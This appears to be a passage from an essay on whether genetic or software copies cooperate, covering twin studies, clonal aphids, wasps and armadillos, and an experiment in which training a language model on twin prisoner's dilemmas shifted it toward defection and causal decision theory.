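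Some evidence suggests that identical twins' choices are correlated even apart from their feelings for each other. Experiments in Sweden and the United States found that genetic differences influence how people play a trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest with another, who may then return some of the proceeds. Genes that affect cooperativeness would make identical twins choose alike more often than fraternal twins do.

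But such a correlation doesn't by itself give a twin a reason to cooperate. A twin who has noticed that she is inclined to cooperate already has the evidence that her genes provide about her sister, and she might learn nothing more about her sister by defecting. This resembles the lesion case. TDT applies only if both twins go through the same reasoning, and sharing genes doesn't guarantee that, because twins have different memories and information.

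A clearer test would have identical twins play a single round with no later contact, and compare how they play against their twin with how they play against a stranger they like as much. It would also need to measure what they believed about the twin's move, to tell whether those who cooperated valued their twin more or expected the twin to match their choice.

### Animals that are clones

Many animals reproduce by cloning, and their behaviour shows whether a relatedness of 1 is enough to produce altruism. Extreme altruism is rare among clones, although Stern and Foster (1996), in *The Evolution of Soldiers in Aphids*, argue that it ought to be common, since any act that does the clone more good than harm should spread. Aphids are small insects that feed on sap, and for most of their life cycle the females produce genetically identical daughters. Yet of about 4,400 species, only around 50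 are known to have soldiers, young aphids that attack predators and in some species never reproduce.

The rarity doesn't seem to come from soldiers being hard to evolve. *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids* cites an estimate that social behaviour has evolved separately at least 17 times in aphids, compared with once in ants.

Stern and Foster point to aphids' movement between groups. If only a share *m* of a soldier's neighbours belong to its clone, its clone gets a benefit of only *mb*, and selection favours producing soldiers only when *mb* is greater than *c*. The cells of an animal's body are also clones, but unrelated cells can't easily mix with them, and most of the body's cells give up reproduction entirely. Altruism is also common in colonies of physically joined, genetically identical animals, such as sponges. In one sea anemone, sterile warriors fight neighbouring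 clones and appear to keep them from mixing.

Abbot, Withgott and Moran (2001) point out in *Genetic conflict and conditional altruism in social aphid colonies* that research on social species has found no simple relationship between kinship and social behaviour. Each colony of the soldier-producing aphid they studied starts from a single female enclosed in a gall, a swelling on a plant, but different clones still mix.

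Stern and Foster treat an aphid from another clone as having a relatedness of about 0, whereas a DefectBot's relatedness to a TDT agent is negative. These are consistent because any one clone is a tiny part of the aphid population, so a random aphid almost certainly doesn't belong to it either. When TDT agents are rare, a DefectBot's relatedness to them is also close to 0.

#### Clones that help

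Clonal aphids can be altruistic even in species that have no soldiers. When a parasitic wasp attacks a grain aphid, the aphid sometimes smears the wasp with a sticky secretion that takes energy to produce. In *Altruistic defence behaviours in aphids*, Wu, Boivin and colleagues (2010) tested whether this protects the aphid itself or only its neighbours. They put 50 wasps, one at a time, in a cage of wheat plants that held groups of 2, 6 or 12 aphids from the same clone, and recorded 6,019 encounters.

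Aphids smeared the wasp in 132 of the encounters. Those that smeared it were no less likely to be stung than those that didn't, and late in a wasp's visit they were more likely to be stung. But smeared wasps spent more time cleaning themselves and laid eggs in the group at a lower rate. Smearing was also more likely to occur in larger groups, where more clone-mates stood to benefit.

This is good evidence that the behaviour helps clone-mates and harms the aphid that does it. It isn't evidence that the aphids recognise copies, because every aphid in the experiment came from one clone. They may just respond to the number of neighbours, which would still mostly help clone-mates if neighbours in the wild are usually clone-mates.

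The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* is a more extreme case. According to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*, a single egg laid in a moth's egg can produce over 2,000 genetically identical wasps. Some become sterile soldiers with large jaws and defend the others against competitors inside the growing caterpillar.

A caterpillar often contains one male clone and one female clone, and the female soldiers kill most of the males. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* argues that the killing benefits even the dead males' genes. A few males can mate with all the females, and when fewer larvae share the food, more females survive to mate with the dead males' remaining brothers. The paper's model puts the best killing rate at about 94–98% of the males in a mixed brood, which agrees quite well with counts from the field. A maximally selfish male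 would resist, since he would have no children of his own, but the killing gives his clone more children in total.

#### Clones that don't

The nine-banded armadillo usually gives birth to four genetically identical young. In *Molecular documentation of polyembryony and the micro-spatial dispersion of clonal sibships*, Prodöhl, Loughry and colleagues (1996) used DNA from 310 armadillos in northern Florida to identify 25 sets of clones. When caught, young clone-mates were on average 55 metres apart and adult clone-mates 456 metres apart. Earlier experiments had found that young armadillos can tell siblings from non-siblings by scent, but there was no evidence that they treated the two differently.

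In *Time Budgets of Wild Nine-Banded Armadillos*, Ancona and Loughry (2009) suggest that armadillos have no time to help each other. Armadillos in western Mississippi spent 77–90% of their active time above ground looking for food, among the highest figures for any mammal. If so, *b* rarely exceeds *c*, and Hamilton's rule doesn't predict altruism even though relatedness is 1. The observations fit this explanation but don't prove it, since armadillos might spend so much time looking for food because they have no social life.

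Even members of the same clone sometimes fight each other. Horned aphids on bamboo leaves butt heads over places to feed. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* (Uematsu, Yang and Foster, 2025) reports 111 fights observed in Taiwan and DNA tests of 75 of the pairs. In 42 of the tested pairs, both aphids belonged to the same clone. Fighting pairs were no less closely related than random pairs from the same colonies, and relatedness made no difference to who won or how long a fight lasted.

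The fights may still benefit the clone. They last about three minutes and cause no visible injuries, and when the two aphids differed in age, the older one won 83% of the time. Uematsu and colleagues suggest that fighting is a quick, low-risk way for aphids to find out which is closer to reproducing, so that a younger aphid gives up its place to an older relative that can make better use of it. The apparent competition between copies could therefore be a way of dividing roles, which aphids need because even clone-mates differ in age and size.

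Clonal organisms that don't discriminate may still be able to recognise each other. *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* cites many reports of recognition in clonal organisms, including plants that adjust the growth of their roots and shoots to the identity of their neighbours.

In *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (2014), Dunn, Dunn and colleagues found that *Copidosoma* soldiers attacked close relatives more often than distant ones. They placed single soldiers with tissue from a developing clone of the opposite sex and watched for an hour. Across 244 trials, soldiers of both sexes showed this pattern, which contradicted both the researchers' expectation and an earlier study. The researchers could only speculate about the cause. One possibility is that soldiers evolved to tell their own species from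 others, and that their treatment of relatives is a side effect.

The animal studies support Hamilton's rule about when selection can favour helping copies, and they count against the idea that copies always help one another. They provide no evidence about correlated choice, because an aphid can smear a wasp without knowing that it has copies or considering what they will do, and selection would favour the same behaviour whatever produced it.

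### Training a language model against itself

An experiment from August 2026 tested an agent that could read that it was playing a copy and explain its choice. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on twin prisoner's dilemmas. In one of them, two vendors each chose whether to hold their price or cut it, and the instructions said that the other vendor was another instance of the same model reading the same text. Each got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. In the donation form, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2.

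The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely and those with below-average grades less likely. A cooperator in a group of 16 scores about 1.13 points less than a defector, by the formula given earlier for a population that meets in random pairs. So whenever a group contained both cooperators and defectors, training strengthened defection, even though each member would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

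Before training, Kimi often reasoned that it should cooperate. In one answer, it first noted that defecting was dominant, then concluded that it was in effect choosing for both players and should cooperate. Over 70 rounds of training, it learned to defect.

The trained model's stated opinions about decision theory changed too. In 1,000 answers to an open question about which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On 130 questions from a benchmark that measures whether a model's views agree with CDT or EDT, 24 of its answers changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and two changed the other way. When asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the original model never said yes, and the trained model said yes 18 times.

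The change depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the model never answered yes, before or after training. In the course of its reasoning, it seemed to reach the same view as most of LessWrong, that cooperation is rational. So the training did not give it a settled belief in CDT.

The experiment also doesn't show that CDT is the better theory for copies. Training rewarded each answer for beating the rest of its group, so the copies were competing for a larger share of the reinforcement, regardless of the points described in the instructions. Nobody is above average if everybody cooperates or everybody defects. One reader who generally prefers FDT thought that, for this reason or a similar one, FDT should probably recommend defection in this setting. If the researchers had instead graded each answer against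 an exact copy of itself, cooperators would have scored 1 and defectors 0, and training would have strengthened cooperation.

The researchers designed the setup to produce the effect as easily as possible, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that mirror the twin dilemma so directly. They expect weaker and noisier pressure in more realistic training with several agents, but have no good estimate of its size. For comparison, two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose FDT in all 100 attempts.
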